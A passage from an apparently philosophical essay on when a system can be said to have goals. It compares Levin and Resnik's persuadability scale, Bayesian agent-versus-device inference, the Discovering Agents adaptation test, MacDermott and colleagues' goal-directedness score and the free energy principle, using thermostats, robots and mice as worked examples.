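The biologist Michael Levin has developed an experimental version of this idea. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that a system has a goal whenever the tools of goal-based sciences, such as control theory and behavioural science, are useful for controlling it as well as predicting its behaviour. They insist on experiments that disturb the system, because complex or unpredictable behaviour alone is not evidence of a goal.

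Their main examples are living tissues. Flatworms' heads degenerate in a barium solution, but the worms adjust the activity of only a handful of genes and soon grow new heads that tolerate barium. In another experiment, a 24-hour treatment started the regrowth of a vertebrate's leg, which continued for a year and a half without the experimenters directing the cells at each step. Levin and Resnik take a large result from a small intervention as a sign that the experimenter has found the right level at which to deal with a system.

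One approach is to rank systems by "persuadability". Changing what a clock does requires altering its mechanism, while dogs and mice respond to training, and people also respond to reasons. On this view, a thermostat counts as an agent because it has persistence and plasticity, while a piece of granite has neither.

The scale is easy to apply to self-repairing machines. A householder can change the temperature of a room by turning a dial, without touching the heater. Engineers could give the six-legged robot a new measure of performance, such as smoothness instead of speed, and leave it to find suitable gaits. Ashby changed the homeostat's responses by punishing it. Changing what a majority voter does, however, requires rebuilding it.

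One objection is that cells merely follow the laws of chemistry. Levin and Resnik reply that brains do too, so this cannot be a reason to deny goals to cells alone. A harder problem is that how useful it is to attribute a goal depends on who is doing so. An engineer with complete plans of the robot might find it just as easy to program a new gait directly, and would then gain little by attributing a goal to the robot, although the robot would be the same. Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency depends on the observer. They also allow that simple homeostasis may be best explained without mentioning agency, which fits awkwardly with their verdict on the thermostat.

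### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis specifies how a system responds to each input. An *agent* hypothesis specifies what the system is trying to achieve and predicts that it will usually take the best available action. If both kinds of hypothesis start out equally probable, then after observing a series of actions,

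P(agent) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to those actions, and D is the corresponding average for the device hypotheses. Both averages give more weight to hypotheses that were more plausible at the start.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell below one in a hundred million. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability was 99.9 per cent. The probability was even higher when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighed the detours. After a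 hundred random moves, the probability was 8 per cent.

In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. The agent hypotheses explained this far better than the device hypotheses if they allowed for a change of goal, but worse if they didn't. The result therefore depends on which goals and changes of goal the observer has thought of.

Whether an observer can infer agency from behaviour also depends on how the observer measures a hypothesis's simplicity. A device description can include a program that calculates the best action for any goal, so it never has to be much longer than the agent description. To preserve a difference in simplicity between the two, the observer has to count the program's running time as well as its length.

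### Changing what actions lead to

Judging agency from actual behaviour alone can give the wrong answer when an effect is accidental. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions given the available information) if its actions had different effects and it had a way of finding this out. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

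Suppose a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It can try to go left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. Experimenters then change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, or so that the mouse usually slips. If repeated trials lead the mouse to try going left instead, it passes the test.

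The same method can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese equally often wherever it stands. If it stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. This resembles experiments in which rats stopped wanting the food that a lever had produced.

The table applies the test to three machines. The last column assumes that the designers know about the change before they build the machine.

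| Machine | Change | Adapts by itself | Adapts if its designers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes |
| Adaptive controller | The motor loses half its strength | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive controller | The motor runs backwards | No | Yes |
| Six-legged robot | A leg breaks off | Yes | Yes |

The adaptive controller adjusts to a weaker motor but not to a reversed one, because its rule works only if the motor's effect is in the expected direction. The six-legged robot depends on fewer assumptions, since it measures what each gait does.

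The 68-kilogram walking robot also changes its steps when a joint loses power, but its network stopped learning after training, so the new steps come from the same policy applied to new sensor readings. *Discovering Agents* counts the training process as an agent but, in general, not the finished policy. Yet we could also describe the six-legged robot as following one fixed policy that turns its test results into new gaits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a more general version of this objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The *Discovering Agents* test requires someone to label some variables as the rules by which a system works and others as its behaviour, but it does not define the difference. Whether a system counts as an agent can therefore depend on the labelling, even when the causal facts are the same.

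If the designers' adaptation counts, almost any well-made object passes the test. A cork does not grow to fit a wider bottle, but its makers would have cut a bigger one, so the cork and its manufacture, taken together, adapt much as the thermostat and its design process do. *Discovering Agents* concludes that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The cork gets all of its goal-directedness that way. The six-legged robot, by contrast, would keep adapting without its designers' help, although they chose the speed that it tries to recover.

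### Scoring how well a goal predicts decisions

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A *utility function* represents the goal by assigning a number to each outcome. So that clumsy systems can have goals too, the method considers every level of success, from the worst possible to the best. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The score is the average of

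ln p − ln (1/n),

where p is the probability that the best of these predictions gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of available actions.

Suppose that a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal that its decisions cannot affect.

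A thermostat that always makes the better choice between "on" and "off" would score 0.69 per decision, the maximum, for keeping the room near its set point. The score measures how well a goal fits what the system actually does. The thermostat still fails the test in *Discovering Agents*, which depends on whether the system would adapt.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for getting it, since its choices are just as predictable. The adaptive controller with the reversed motor would also get a high score for holding the speed at 2, because it consistently makes the worse choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such systems a negative score instead. But then the controller would seem to be avoiding a speed of 2, whereas an engineer would say it is failing to reach that speed.

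They also prove a theorem that limits what we can infer about self-repair from such scores. If a decision can affect an end only through certain means, the system scores at least as high for the means as for the end. Suppose repairing a probe's drill takes no time, so it affects the number of samples only through the drill's condition. The probe's repairs will then seem at least as strongly directed at having a working drill as at collecting samples. A high score for staying in working order is therefore no evidence that a machine values this for its own sake.

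### The free energy principle

The *free energy principle*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, lets an observer describe a very wide range of things as if they had expectations and acted on them. As Mann and Pain (2022) explain in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, its advocates hold that living systems maintain a stable boundary by making their sensory states less unexpected. In doing so, they appear to model the world outside. The "energy" is a quantity from information theory, not physical energy.

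The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. Mann and Pain illustrate this with car accidents, which may be more common among drivers wearing coats. If rain explains both the coats and the accidents, then once we know that it is raining, we learn nothing more about the risk from knowing that a driver is wearing a coat. Friston treats a bacterium's membrane as a blanket. The bacterium keeps working to maintain this boundary, unlike a drop of ink in water, which soon loses its own.

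In a simplified notation, free energy is

F = −ln P(o) + D.

P(o) is the probability the system's model assigns to an observation o, so the first term is larger for more surprising observations. D is zero or more and measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of o are from the best ones its model allows. A system can reduce F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it gets less surprising observations.

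Suppose we describe a thermostat as having a model that gives readings near 20 degrees a probability of 0.9 and colder readings 0.1. The surprise is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 for a cold reading and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 for one near 20. When the thermostat heats the room, it reduces its surprise, as if it had expected warmth and made the expectation come true. But we chose the model to fit the thermostat's behaviour, and we could do the same for anything that stays within a narrow range of states. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston similarly writes that it "looks as if" we make simplifying approximations. An as-if description can be mathematically correct even if no part of the system makes an inference.

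Davoody Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept that even a cup of tea cooling to room temperature is goal-directed in a basic sense. They distinguish agents by *temporal depth*, or how far a system's model reaches into the past or future. An agent's model includes the consequences of actions it might take. The tea's next temperature depends only on the present temperatures of the tea and the room, whereas the person drinking it can consider adding cold milk, or take a careful sip to find out how hot it is. Such an agent minimises *expected* free energy, which is how undesirable it expects an action's results to be, minus the information it expects to gain. On this view, natural selection can be modelled as reducing free energy but is not an agent, because it does not compare possible futures. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and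 Intentional Behaviour*, likewise distinguish reactive from sentient behaviour, and describe intentional behaviour as driven by a preferred endpoint.

By this criterion, the thermostat and the adaptive controller are not agents, since they respond only to present or past readings. The six-legged robot predicts one trial ahead. It chooses its next gait by the predicted speed and the uncertainty of that prediction, which is close to weighing performance against information. The Remote Agent's planner works much further ahead. It would qualify as an agent even though it has not learned its model, but it would not qualify under accounts based on a history of learning.

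Temporal depth, however, is hard to infer from behaviour. The network that copied correct decisions about the drill would repair it in the same cases as a planner, but without predicting anything. If a system must actually predict to have depth, we have to look inside it or test it in conditions its training did not cover. If it only has to behave as if it predicts, the copying network has as much depth as the planner, at least in familiar cases.

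### Cheap goals, rival goals and missing histories

Any behaviour maximises something. A stone that falls into a pond could be said to want to fall into that pond at that moment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system whose actions are fully predictable gets the maximum score on their measure of goal-directedness if its goal can be to perform exactly those actions, so they think it would be uninformative to score a language model for producing the text it produces. They avoid the problem by considering only goals that concern the effects of actions, and mention that one could also penalise complicated goals.

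These remedies do not exclude a marble in a bowl. If we treat the marble's direction as a choice among several, it is always the best one for reaching the bottom, and reaching the bottom is a simple goal that concerns an effect. But "it rolls downhill" predicts the marble's motion just as well, and the marble would not roll differently if rolling had different results. We can therefore answer the objection that goals are too easy to attribute by combining a score with a comparison of rival explanations or a test of adaptation. The free energy principle remains open to this objection until someone adds a requirement such as temporal depth.

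Even if a system clearly has some goal, several goals may fit what it does. MacDermott and colleagues studied this in a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, where a program had to reach a goal region. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success became weaker evidence of deliberate aim. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always went to the nearest part of the region, so its behaviour looked aimed at only those squares.

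Experiments can rule out some of these rivals. If someone blocked the nearest squares, a program whose goal was to reach only those squares would keep trying to reach them, while one whose goal was to reach any square in the region would go elsewhere. But experiments compare only the possibilities the experimenter includes. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that if a model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the method will wrongly identify the means as the end. An engineer who left the samples out of the model would conclude that the probe valued its drill for its own sake. This is a reason to test more variables, as in any causal investigation, rather than to think that no goal is the right one.

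The remaining objection is that behaviour leaves out history. The accidental double of the six-legged robot would match the original on every behavioural test. This is easy to accept on Dennett's standard, because attributing a goal predicts both robots equally well. History is harder to ignore when a system fails. Levin and Resnik hold that an embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts, but that embryo's behaviour alone would hardly support the attribution. We attribute the goal because we know how other embryos develop, just as an engineer calls the reversed controller faulty because of what it was built to do.

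Mann and Pain argue that any system that persists by minimising free energy also meets Millikan's conditions for having a proper function. If they are right, the free energy principle does account for history, because a system that has kept itself going this way has a past that can give it functions. Their argument fits a bacterium, which has to act to stay alive, better than it fits a robot that can sit idle.
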